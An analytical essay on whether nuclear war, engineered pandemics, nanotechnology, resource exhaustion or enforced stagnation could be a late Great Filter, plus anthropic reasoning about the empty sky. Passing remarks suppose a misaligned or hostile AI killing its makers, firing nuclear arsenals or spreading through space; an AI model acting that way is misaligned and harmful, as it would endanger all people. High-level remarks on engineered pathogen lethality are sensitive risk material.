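# Late Great Filter candidates and what they imply for existential risk priorities

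## What would something have to do to be a late Great Filter?

The Great Filter is the set of obstacles that together make it extremely improbable for a lifeless star system to produce a civilisation that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in an essay, *The Great Filter* (1998), as a way of thinking about the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The universe holds an enormous number of stars, many far older than the Sun, yet nobody has seen an extraterrestrial civilisation, a signal from one, or any engineering on the scale of planets and stars. This observation is called the Great Silence. Humanity is partway along the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation, so part of the filter may lie behind it and part ahead. People who study human extinction are interested in the part ahead.

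Hanson's list of steps along the path starts with the right kind of star system, followed by a self-reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity's present stage is next, and the last step is a "colonization explosion", in which the descendants of one planet's life spread outward and visibly rework the matter they reach. Hanson did not mean the list to be complete.

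The silence needs explaining only if there is some reason to expect that last step. Hanson's reason is mostly evolutionary. He argues that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could use, and that a few colonists are enough to fill a new one even if everyone else stays home. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how long this would take. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of light speed, it might take twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so there has been plenty of time.

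Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, argue that a colonisation explosion would be easy to detect by now. They were replying to an objection they met at an astronomy symposium, where critics said the search for extraterrestrial life had barely begun. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, since we wouldn't need sensitive instruments to notice if another civilisation had dismantled Jupiter. Quiet civilisations that never leave home could still have escaped notice, but the filter concerns visible expansion, so if the galaxy were full of them, something would still be stopping them from expanding.

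Biologists have plausible accounts of the past steps in which none looks especially hard, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how our descendants reach the stars. Hanson concluded that the biologists and the optimists cannot both be right, and the easier the past steps were, the worse the future looks.

The early filter is the part of the Great Filter that lies before humanity's present stage, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. The late filter lies between the present stage and visible expansion through space. Its strength is expressed by the passing probability, *q*, which is the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand visibly. *q* could be low without anyone dying. If travel between the stars were practically impossible, for example, civilisations might thrive without ever expanding. A late filter is therefore different from an existential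 risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### The arithmetic

The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. Let *P* be the chance that a given star has produced a visibly expanding civilisation by now. The expected number of such civilisations is 10²² × *P*. Since we see none, this number cannot be much more than one, so *P* is around 10⁻²² or lower.

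Chances along a chain multiply, which makes it convenient to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A *P* of 10⁻²² is a filter of 22 orders of magnitude, and the contributions of the separate steps simply add up:

early filter + late filter ≈ 22, where late filter = −log₁₀ *q*

Hanson illustrates the total with eleven steps, each with a 1% chance of success, which multiply to 10⁻²², as Wilman and colleagues spell out. Nine are biological steps with an expected time of about 30 billion years each, compared with the roughly 0.3 billion years that a hard step seems to have taken on Earth. Another is having the right sort of planet around the right sort of star. The last is our own 1% chance of "not destroying ourselves soon (or permanently banning colonization)". Hanson presented the even split only as an illustration, and the question of how much of the filter lies in the last step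 motivated his essay.

What a disaster contributes depends on how few civilisations it spares.

| Civilisations that get past it | Orders of magnitude supplied | Left to explain, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 13 |

A catastrophe that ends 90% of civilisations at our stage would account for just one of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million avoids a fate such as nuclear war or ecological disaster, and he pointed out that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained.

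Even a small share of the filter, measured on the same logarithmic scale, would make our chances low. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, counted only visible stars that are already billions of years old. There are more than 10²⁰ of these, which implies a filter of at least 20 orders of magnitude. If a tenth of those orders of magnitude lies ahead of us, the late filter is at least two orders of magnitude strong, and our chance of starting a visible wave of colonisation is below 1%.

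The more civilisations reach our stage, the stronger the late filter has to be. If *N* of them reached it early enough for us to see the results, *N* × *q* must be no more than about one to explain the silence. If the early filter accounts for all 22 orders of magnitude, *N* is roughly one (us) and no late filter is needed. If a billion civilisations got this far, something must have stopped all but about one in a billion.

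### Four tests for a candidate

To account for a large part of the filter, a danger has to stop nearly every civilisation permanently. It has to act before survivors can settle worlds beyond its reach, and it must leave behind nothing that would itself expand visibly.

The first requirement is that a late Great Filter stop practically every civilisation that gets far enough to face it. Bostrom ruled out asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions because they are matters of chance. They might destroy many civilisations, but others would be lucky, and a single survivor is enough to spread across space where we could see it. Bostrom wrote that it is therefore not sufficient for a danger to have a significant probability of destroying humanity. Someone who puts the risk from a new weapon at 10% may think that such weapons destroy about one civilisation in ten, which would make them negligible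 as a filter. Or they may think there is a 10% chance that such weapons destroy practically every civilisation that invents them, which would make them a plausible candidate.

In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) used the same point to argue that the most familiar candidates, global warming and nuclear war, are far too unreliable to be the Great Filter. He wrote that "there's no way global warming kills 999,999,999 in every billion civilizations" (quoted on the EA Forum's Great Filter topic page). Some civilizations would cut their emissions in time, and we would have met them.

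This is a good objection to treating any one of these dangers as the whole filter. It has less force against treating them as parts of it, because the filter can have many parts whose strengths add. But nine orders of magnitude would take thirty independent dangers that half of all civilisations survive, so a strong late filter needs at least a few components that are close to universal. Alien civilisations presumably differ in biology, politics and luck, so the cause would have to be something they share despite those differences. Bostrom suggested a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. Hanson made a similar demand of theories in which aliens mature into peaceful stay-at-homes. For these theories to explain much, that outcome has to follow very reliably from situations like ours, and their proponents had given no reason to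 expect that.

Permanence is a harder requirement to meet than it sounds. In *Existential risks*, an earlier paper, Bostrom distinguished "endurable" global risks from terminal ones, and counted even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it ended. The Great Silence requires a stricter standard, because on its timescale a thousand-year collapse is only a delay. A species on one of the older planets could have gone through a thousand such collapses and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

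Hanson carried this much further in a blog post, *Two Types of Future Filters*. Suppose a disaster kills every human, or even most many-celled life. Complex cells and sex would probably survive, and Earth may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years. Hanson doubted that life had passed any very hard step since many-celled organisms became visible in the fossil record half a billion years ago, because brains have grown steadily since then. Something as capable as humans would probably evolve again in that time, so on this view even human extinction is a delay rather than a filter.

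Recent climate modelling supports a window this long. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) ran a three-dimensional climate model under a brightening Sun. They found that plant life could last another 1.35 billion years if plants starve below the conventional carbon dioxide limit, or 1.84 billion if some can live on much less. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) used a simpler model and found that complex life on land very likely has more than about one billion years left.

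The weaker premise is that no recent step was hard. In 1998 Hanson had been less sure of this, listing language as a possible final hard step and citing biologists who stressed that substantial tool use had evolved only once. If a step with an expected time of thirty billion years separates other clever mammals from us, life has about a 5% chance of repeating it within 1.5 billion years, and human extinction would be close to permanent after all.

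Re-evolution also helps less than it seems against a universal danger, because the next intelligent species would face it too. About 65 million years separate the end of the dinosaurs from us. At that pace, 1.5 billion years leaves room for some 23 further attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds, counting ours, is about one in 42,000. That reduces a filter of six orders of magnitude by 1.4. Re-evolution therefore rules out, as late filters, dangers that a fair share of civilisations would survive on any given try, but it barely weakens a danger that stops almost every attempt. It also doesn't help against a permanent lockdown, such as a world government that blocks expansion for as long as life lasts, which Hanson took about as seriously as the destructive possibilities.

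A late filter would also have to strike before a civilisation becomes able to survive it. A devastating war would probably have to come before people disperse across the solar system, Hanson noted in 1998, unless the weapons could destroy the Sun. An ecological collapse would have to come before a civilisation can do without its biology, for instance through machine intelligence. Once colonies are too widely spread for a single disaster to reach them all, survivors can resettle whatever is lost. There may not be much time before that happens. Hanson thought fast self-reproducing probes might be possible within a few centuries, and Bostrom allowed anything from decades to millennia. Timing also counts against asteroids. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once in a hundred million years, according to Wilman and colleagues, so the chance of one in any given thousand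 years is about one in 100,000.

Finally, the disaster must leave the sky looking empty. Katja Grace, whose undergraduate thesis prompted much of *Beware future filters*, pointed out that this excludes any catastrophe that itself spreads through space. A misaligned AI that killed its makers and went on to convert the surrounding stars would be as visible as any civilisation. The same goes for "grey goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) if it expands rapidly, so Hanson kept only the slow-spreading kind on the list. Our existence also rules out a few more exotic disasters. The EA Forum page quotes Grace as saying that anything that would destroy everyone in the observable universe at once "is out".

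A danger can fail every one of these tests and still deserve more attention than any other problem. A 50% chance of a war that ends humanity would be an extreme existential risk, but it would account for only 0.3 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude. An asteroid on a collision course with Earth would matter enormously to us, but it would not be evidence about other planets. A late filter can also be a small part of the total and still determine whether humanity survives. Bostrom noted that the Great Filter could lie both behind us and ahead of us. If 19 of the 22 orders of magnitude are behind us, the remaining three leave humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through.

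## Could nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology, resource exhaustion or stagnation stop nearly every civilisation?

### Nuclear war

Astronomers blamed nuclear weapons for the silence well before Hanson named the Great Filter. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a civilisation with such weapons either destroys itself or learns to "live with other groups in mutual respect". They thought that civilisations that learn this lose their territorial and aggressive instincts, and with them any wish to take over the galaxy. Hanson, who quotes them, objected that nobody has found a link between how warlike a group is and how much it colonises, after accounting for the tendency of temporarily powerful groups to do more of both. He added that social scientists expect competing populations to fill new niches and also to avoid very damaging wars. A civilisation could therefore survive and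 colonise peacefully, and Sagan and Newman's theory explains the silence only if almost none do.

The self-destruction half of the theory depends on whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. It would most likely do so through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cause about 6 billion famine deaths, assuming 150 million tonnes of smoke and no international food trade. Roughly two billion people would survive. The estimate omits fallout, ozone damage and the loss of fertiliser and transport, so the death toll could be higher.

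It could also be lower. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties about how modern cities would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, while the world now has about 12,000.

Even pessimists do not predict that nuclear war would cause human extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade too cold to grow food, yet calls extinction "debatable". The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries and expected "pockets of survivors" even in the most severe scenario. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could probably keep feeding themselves. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a team that studied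 whether a hostile AI could exterminate humanity. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even if an AI fired every nuclear warhead, some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

Nuclear war at today's scale therefore seems likely to only delay a civilisation. But our survival so far may make the danger look smaller than it is. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Cold War had killed us all, so surviving it tells us little about the odds. A few individuals prevented war in several crises, and their decisions may have been flukes. If so, he wrote, the nuclear filter "could be essentially absolute".

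But this selection effect hides only the wars that leave no survivors. If nuclear wars are common and usually leave a billion or two people alive, most people asking the question should remember one, and we don't. Any luck we have already had in avoiding nuclear war also counts towards the early filter. Lacki himself doubted that the Cold War standoff was inevitable even on Earth, and nuclear war could be the filter only if something like that standoff arose on almost every inhabited planet.

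Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a future war fought with far larger arsenals, which would be a better candidate. Such a war might come closer to Hanson's one survivor in a million, but we would still need to explain why nearly every species builds such arsenals and then uses them.

### Engineered pandemics

Only a couple of national leaders can start a full-scale nuclear war. Biotechnology could give comparable power to a great many people, and Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a simple model of what follows. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. They act independently, and the first attack always succeeds. The chance that a civilisation lasts *y* years is then

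C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y), which is close to e^(−E × P × y) when *P* is small.

Suppose a million people (*E*) are able to end their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so per year. The total risk is then about 0.1% a year. Half of all civilisations are gone in about 700 years, and after some 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ is left. Sotos noted that this is about as much as a Great Filter would have to remove. To gauge how large *E* might become, he counted the author names on eight years of scientific articles about genetic techniques. He found more than 1.5 million, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles.

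The model gives a good reason to expect the same danger in every civilisation. Sotos argued that any creature that evolved must pass on hereditary information, and that copying errors will give it hereditary diseases. It will want to cure these diseases, and the knowledge needed to cure them can also be used to cause them. It will probably have this knowledge before it can settle other worlds, while its population is still crowded onto one planet.

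The trouble is the 56,000 years. A civilisation that settles other worlds sooner may escape, and nothing in the model suggests that settlement takes so long. If it takes 500 years and ends the danger, 61% of civilisations survive Sotos's example. That is a filter of 0.2 orders of magnitude. A much stronger filter needs a much higher hazard (the chance per year of being destroyed):

| Civilisations that survive 500 years | Orders of magnitude supplied | Hazard per year | Yearly chance per person, if a million can act |
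|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.9% | about 1 in 110 million |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 2.7% | about 1 in 36 million |
| 1 in 10²² | 22 | about 10% | about 1 in 10 million |

A reduction of two orders of magnitude is plausible on these numbers. It requires each person to be about nine times as dangerous as in Sotos's example, which he called optimistic. Slower interstellar settlement has a similar effect. If settlement takes 5,000 years, his original risk of 0.1% a year leaves about one civilisation in 150 surviving.

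Sotos proposed to model each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own risks, and admitted that exponential colonisation would mean reworking the model. He played down that possibility because the galaxy is visibly not full, but this is circular because the model is meant to explain why the galaxy is not full.

The larger numbers also depend on the assumption that every civilisation faces the same constant hazard. Suppose instead that one civilisation in a thousand is careful, or lucky in its biology, and faces a hundredth of the usual hazard. More than half of these would survive 56,000 years. About one civilisation in 1,700 would then survive overall, and a filter of 24 orders of magnitude would shrink to little more than three. Long-run survival depends almost entirely on the safest civilisations, which a model of identical civilisations leaves out.

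Defences would lower the hazard too. Sotos doubted that they would eliminate it, since attackers could keep inventing new agents, each needing its own countermeasure. Influenza A alone has about 880 million variants that differ at two points in its genome, though he acknowledged that only a small fraction of such variants would behave differently. A vaccine also has to reach billions of people before the disease does. These difficulties don't show that the danger stays constant for centuries. Some defences, such as isolating a community, work without knowing the microbe in advance.

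The assumption about lethality matters most. Sotos counted only civilisations able to communicate between the stars, so his civilisations "end" when they fall silent. He noted that a weapon could silence one without being very lethal if it disrupted the industries a crowded planet depends on. Such a collapse would explain a missing radio signal, but it isn't a late filter if the survivors rebuild. Vermeer pointed out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. His team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off, which an attacker would have to find and kill by other means.

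### Nanotechnology

Advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, might supply those means. Grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines, could permanently end intelligent life on a planet without spreading beyond it, because it could destroy even the microbes from which intelligent life might evolve again.

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of runaway replicators in *Engines of Creation*, later argued that manufacturing does not need replicators that can survive in the wild. A factory can copy its own parts while still depending on supplied materials and power, so an accident with one would not spread. Someone would have to deliberately build a replicator that survives in the wild, and would gain little from it except as a weapon.

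Ordinary weapons made in very large numbers may be a bigger worry. A war between states with nanotechnology could produce swarms of small robots that keep hunting people after both governments have fallen. The robots would kill people on islands and in isolated villages, whom a nuclear war or a plague would probably miss. If cheap manufacturing also makes a first strike tempting, different species might each end up fighting this kind of war. This is speculative, though, and nobody has shown that the attacker would usually have the advantage, let alone that nearly every such arms race ends in extinction.

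Nanotechnology would also make escape easier. Hanson expected it to make possible self-reproducing probes weighing less than a kilogram, and Bostrom suggested that probes might use it to copy themselves from the rock of a moon or asteroid. Nanotechnological weapons could still come first, since crossing a continent is much easier than crossing interstellar space, but the gap might be short. If nanotechnology lets a civilisation spread out of reach within 50 years, the hazard must be about 9% a year to stop 99 of every 100 civilisations. That is ten times the annual hazard needed if spreading takes 500 years. Nanotechnology could therefore be a strong filter only if it is extremely dangerous and destroys civilisations very soon after they develop it.

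### Resource exhaustion

Civilisations might also exhaust the resources they need. *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020) suggested that very few could spread through even their own solar system before running out. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's "sustainability solution" of 2009 had put the collapse later. As Wilman and colleagues summarise it, civilisations that try to grow exponentially across the galaxy overextend themselves and collapse before anyone can detect them. Any that remain grow slowly, within the limits of their surroundings.

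Exponential growth can't go on for long on one planet. Wilman and colleagues report a projection in which human energy use keeps growing by 2.6% a year. By about 2250 it would be about 300 times today's level, and the waste heat alone would begin to warm the planet. Cleaner energy would not help, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat whatever its source. Within about a century, meeting demand would take the equivalent of solar panels covering more than a fifth of Earth's land.

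Wilman and colleagues also describe a stable alternative, in which the population levels off and each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, which they consider enough for a high quality of life. The equivalent of less than 10% solar coverage would supply that energy, even for a population several times its present size. They suggest that any lasting civilisation may need a stable population and stable energy use, and that the difficulty of achieving this could be a late filter.

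The projection does not show that civilisations usually fail to achieve it. Energy gets more expensive and heat more unpleasant long before either is fatal, which gives people decades to change course. The heat limit applies only to energy used on the planet, so a society determined to keep growing would have a reason to move its industry into space. Vermeer's team thought ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Making Earth uninhabitable would take a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, which nobody would make by accident.

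A collapse might still be permanent if it could happen only after the easy resources were gone. Our ancestors began with coal and oil near the surface, but survivors would find mostly deposits that are hard to reach. Wood and water power could replace some of this fuel, though wood holds less energy and water power works only in certain places. But ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal, and some technical knowledge would probably survive. Recovery might take much longer than the first industrial revolution did. For collapse to count as a filter, recovery would have to fail for many millions of years, while forests regrew and new fuel slowly formed, and on planets with quite different supplies of fuel and metal.

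The galactic version explains why nobody expands very fast, but slow expansion would be visible too. At a hundredth of Bostrom's slower speed, colonists would still cross the galaxy in about two billion years, and some planets have had a longer head start than that. A collapsed empire would also leave ruins and scattered colonies, and any of those colonies might recover. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) reviews the related idea that we live in a "postcolonization wasteland" which earlier civilisations stripped and abandoned. Our untouched asteroid belt and gas giants make this hard to believe.

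### Stagnation and self-limitation

A civilisation might instead survive comfortably but never spread to other stars. The simplest reason would be a technological plateau. Hanson considered the possibility that interstellar space is much harsher than it looks, so that even tough machines cannot cross it at useful speeds. This would be a more universal cause than any weapon, because physics is the same everywhere and even good government could not overcome it.

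There is little evidence for such a barrier. Hanson thought in 1998 that slow, self-sufficient interstellar ships were already nearly feasible for a society rich enough to build them. Bostrom was reluctant to call anything permanently impossible unless it conflicted with a hard physical limit. A plateau with some other cause, such as running out of affordable research, would have to last, since a thousand years without progress would only be another delay.

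Perhaps civilisations could expand but prefer not to. Wilman and colleagues raise the possibility that they tend to make better use of energy instead of using ever more of it. The standard objection is that a single exception is enough to defeat this explanation. As Bostrom put it, "It takes but one match to start a fire". A contented civilisation could also change its mind after fifty thousand years and still be able to expand.

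A few colonists from any civilisation would be enough to make an exception. Hanson argued that selection would then favour those who left. He noted that crabgrass spreads without any purpose of doing so, and that creatures whose aims lead them to reproduce more come to dominate the future, whatever the majority thinks of those aims. Even if some event removed a whole population's desire to colonise, he expected the desire to return as long as people remained free to differ.

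The idea that civilisations dwindle away has much the same problem. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposed depopulation as a late filter. Average births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and he projected a further fall to about 1.35 in the 2200s. On that path, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, drops to about 10 million by 2549 and reaches 10,000 just after the year 3000. If births settled at 0.6 per woman, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) also extrapolated the decline and projected that the last people would die in 334 to 369 years.

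Dougan expected aliens to follow the same course. A species that builds a civilisation has few predators, learns to keep its infants alive and probably invents contraception. As life improves, its members find more attractive things to do than raise children. He argued that machines would not carry on without them, because machines will never be conscious and will stop working when nobody needs them.

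These long extrapolations rest on about sixty years of data and treat the population as one group with one birth rate. A community of eight million, about a thousandth of the people alive today, would number more than a billion after 500 years if it grew by 1% a year. It would have to keep most of its children, which is difficult, but only a few communities anywhere would have to succeed. Dougan mentions that populations might shrink and recover in cycles but dismisses this for lack of evidence. There is also no evidence yet of a species shrinking to extinction by choice. As for the machines, a probe could follow its instructions without being conscious.

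Enforced restraint is a better answer to the problem of the single exception, because it prevents exceptions. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson divided late filters into disasters of "too little" and "too much" coordination. Wars and similar catastrophes belong to the first kind, since a strong enough world government might have prevented them. The second kind is a permanent lockdown, in which such a government forbids expansion, perhaps by banning the technology or only its use. Its motive could be self-preservation, since colonists light years away would be beyond its control and might one day become more powerful. A government that controlled who could reproduce and who could leave would also stop the selection that undermines voluntary restraint.

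This solves the problem of exceptions within a civilisation, but not among civilisations. Nearly all of them would have to form such governments, and nearly all those governments would have to make the same choice. The ban would also have to last. Sotos's formula, applied to governments, implies that a regime with even odds of surviving a billion years could have an annual risk of collapse of no more than about one in 1.4 billion. No human institution has come anywhere near that. Hanson found it hard to imagine such a lockdown lasting, though he also thought the death of all life on Earth was unlikely.

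The two kinds of disaster might combine. Sotos did not know whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could remove the danger posed by individuals with biological weapons. A government with that much surveillance could also stop every unauthorised space launch. If only one civilisation in a hundred coordinated well enough to survive its own weapons, and 99% of those survivors permanently prevented expansion into space, one in ten thousand would expand, which makes a filter of four orders of magnitude. Hanson concluded that he did not know whether more or less world government would offer better protection.

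## How strongly does the empty sky suggest that a late filter exists?

The Great Silence is evidence for a late filter only to the extent that we would expect to see other civilizations without one. If the early steps were hard enough to leave the sky empty on their own, we don't need a late filter to explain the silence.

Let *p* be someone's credence in a strong late filter before looking at the sky, and let *s* be the chance that the early steps alone would leave it empty. If a strong late filter guarantees silence, Bayes' rule gives the credence after looking:

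p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

For example, if *p* is 1% and the early steps had a 50% chance of producing silence, the silence raises the probability of a late filter only to about 2%. If they had a 1% chance, it raises the probability to about 50%. Two people who agree about the sky and about every future danger can reach probabilities that differ by a factor of 25 because they disagree about biology.

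### Uncertainty about the early steps

The impression that *s* must be tiny often comes from the Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

*R\** is the number of stars formed per year, *f_p* the fraction with planets, and *n_e* the number of habitable planets per system with planets. *f_l* is the fraction of those habitable planets that develop life, *f_i* the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and *f_c* the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is how many years they stay detectable. People usually multiply their best guesses for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this creates the paradox, because it treats guesses as certain.

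Sandberg and colleagues used a toy example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when the researchers repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

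The origin of life is by far the most uncertain part of the Drake equation. Nobody has observed life arising from non-life, and the time needed to assemble a molecule by chance can grow exponentially with its size. Life appeared fairly early on Earth, but that is only weak evidence that it starts easily, because observers arise only on planets where life began. Sandberg and colleagues therefore modelled the number of origins of life per habitable planet as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

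The average for *N* was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The estimated chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. A second method, which recombined values from the published literature, gave 30% and 10%.

These figures do not yet account for the silence. Finding no civilisation around a thousand nearby stars would raise them only to 53% and 39%. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises them to 99.6% and 85%. In the second case, the median estimate for *f_l* fell by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation hardly changed. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

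The 38% only approximates the *s* in the formula above, because *f_c* and *L* include late steps. But even with every factor except *f_l* set to its most optimistic published value, they found a 32% chance of an empty observable universe. With *s* at 32%, a 1% credence in a strong late filter rises to about 3%.

That depends heavily on the 50 orders of magnitude. The calculation below keeps the centre at one origin per planet and assumes that each of the 10²² stars has one habitable planet and that the early steps after life begins are all easy. Under these assumptions, *s* is roughly the chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10²².

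| Standard deviation for life's origin, in orders of magnitude | Chance of silence from this step alone (*s*) | A 1% late filter rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.0005% | over 99.9% |

Someone who thought biochemistry had established the rate at which life arises to within about ten orders of magnitude should find the silence alarming. The case for a much wider range rests partly on a model of protein folding. A protein that had to find its shape by random search would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Sandberg and colleagues considered it speculative that chemistry had a similar shortcut before evolution began. A critic could reply that we also have little reason to take a purely random search seriously, and so should give extremely low rates less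 weight.

Another objection is that Sandberg and colleagues treated ignorance about the past and the future unequally. They gave the origin of life 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty and *f_c* only two, although they acknowledged that the researchers whose estimates they used probably intended a broader range. They also said that their conclusion could change if *f_c* were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have shown that correlations between the factors could also matter, though Sandberg and colleagues found only a modest effect in the two cases they checked.

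Treating early and late filters unequally seems mostly justified. The probability of a large molecule assembling by chance can easily be as low as 10⁻⁵⁰. It is much harder to think of a war, plague or government that would stop all but one civilisation in 10²⁰.

### The argument from our own existence

Ord also co-wrote a later paper that points the other way. It relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation they predict. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Under SIA, a person who wakes up knowing only this should think tails 100 times as likely as heads.

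Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied the rule to the Great Filter. If the early filter is weaker, the late one must be stronger to explain the empty sky, but more planets also reach our stage, so there are more observers in our situation. SIA therefore gives more weight to worlds where most civilisations at our stage are about to fail. It also gives less weight to a universe in which life almost never starts, which is the possibility Sandberg and colleagues relied on.

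SIA can make a large late filter probable even if it initially seemed very unlikely. Mark Xu gives an example in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a critique based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Someone gives one chance in a billion to half the filter lying ahead, and otherwise expects a late filter of at most one order of magnitude. If the total filter is 22 orders of magnitude, 10¹¹ civilisations reach our stage in the first case and about ten in the second. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of the first case by ten billion, which raises its probability to about 91%.

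Stuart Armstrong replied in *SIA won't doom you* that the result depends on timing and on which worlds one considers possible. SIA gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations at our stage now, which could include a galaxy where life everywhere took billions of years to start and nobody has had time to expand yet. He constructed sets of possible worlds in which SIA left the odds of a late filter unchanged or lowered them, and he guessed that its true effect was minor. Grace answered in the comments that his examples worked only because he had made the early-filter worlds larger. She argued that SIA still makes a late filter more likely when the worlds compared are the same size.

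Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, dealt with part of the timing problem by counting only civilisations that appear at the universe's present age, in space that nobody has yet taken. In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random at a rate γ. A fraction *q* of them expand in all directions at speed *v*, and nobody new can evolve in the space they fill. The number of observers like us is then proportional to

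γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s₀)

where *s₀* is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. The exponential is the fraction of space still free. Olson and Ord were radically uncertain about γ and gave each order of magnitude equal weight, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ in front, and adding up over all values of γ leaves 1/(q × v³ × s₀). A prior P(*q*) therefore becomes proportional to P(*q*)/*q*, and a prior P(*v*) to P(*v*)/*v*³.

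This is because halving the share of civilisations that expand allows twice as many to appear before space fills up. Someone who starts with equal credence in *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01 gives them weights of 2 and 100 after the update, and so becomes about 98% confident in the lower value. Someone who starts with 1% credence in *q* = one in a million and 99% in *q* = 0.5 becomes about 99.98% confident in the lower value. The silence alone might have raised that 1% to only about 3%.

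In this model, the estimate of *q* stays the same whether or not a survey finds expanding civilisations. The pessimism goes away only once humanity itself begins to expand, when we no longer need the forecast. If *q* is the product of several independent probabilities, including the probability of surviving, SIA lowers the estimate of each one in the same way, so we cannot attribute a low *q* entirely to something harmless, such as a lack of interest in space travel.

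Olson and Ord suggested a test of this reasoning, which also predicts that interstellar travel will be surprisingly slow. If fast spacecraft prove practical, that would discredit the pessimism about survival as well. But their equations weaken the test. If a survey could detect every expanding civilisation whose light has had time to reach us, and found none, the reasoning would no longer predict slow travel, but its prediction about *q* would remain. They did not estimate how close existing astronomical data come to such a survey.

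Many people reject SIA because of what it implies in other cases. In Bostrom's example of the "presumptuous philosopher", physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Grace's argument has the same form, and Olson and Ord acknowledged that there are reasons to be sceptical of SIA.

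Rejecting SIA does not remove the whole problem, though. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, a summary of her thesis, Grace argued that its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, usually makes a late filter more likely too. This assumption favours worlds in which people like us make up a larger fraction of all observers of some chosen kind. If that kind includes our descendants, a late filter increases our fraction by removing most of them. The result depends on which observers are counted, and philosophers have not agreed on how to decide that.

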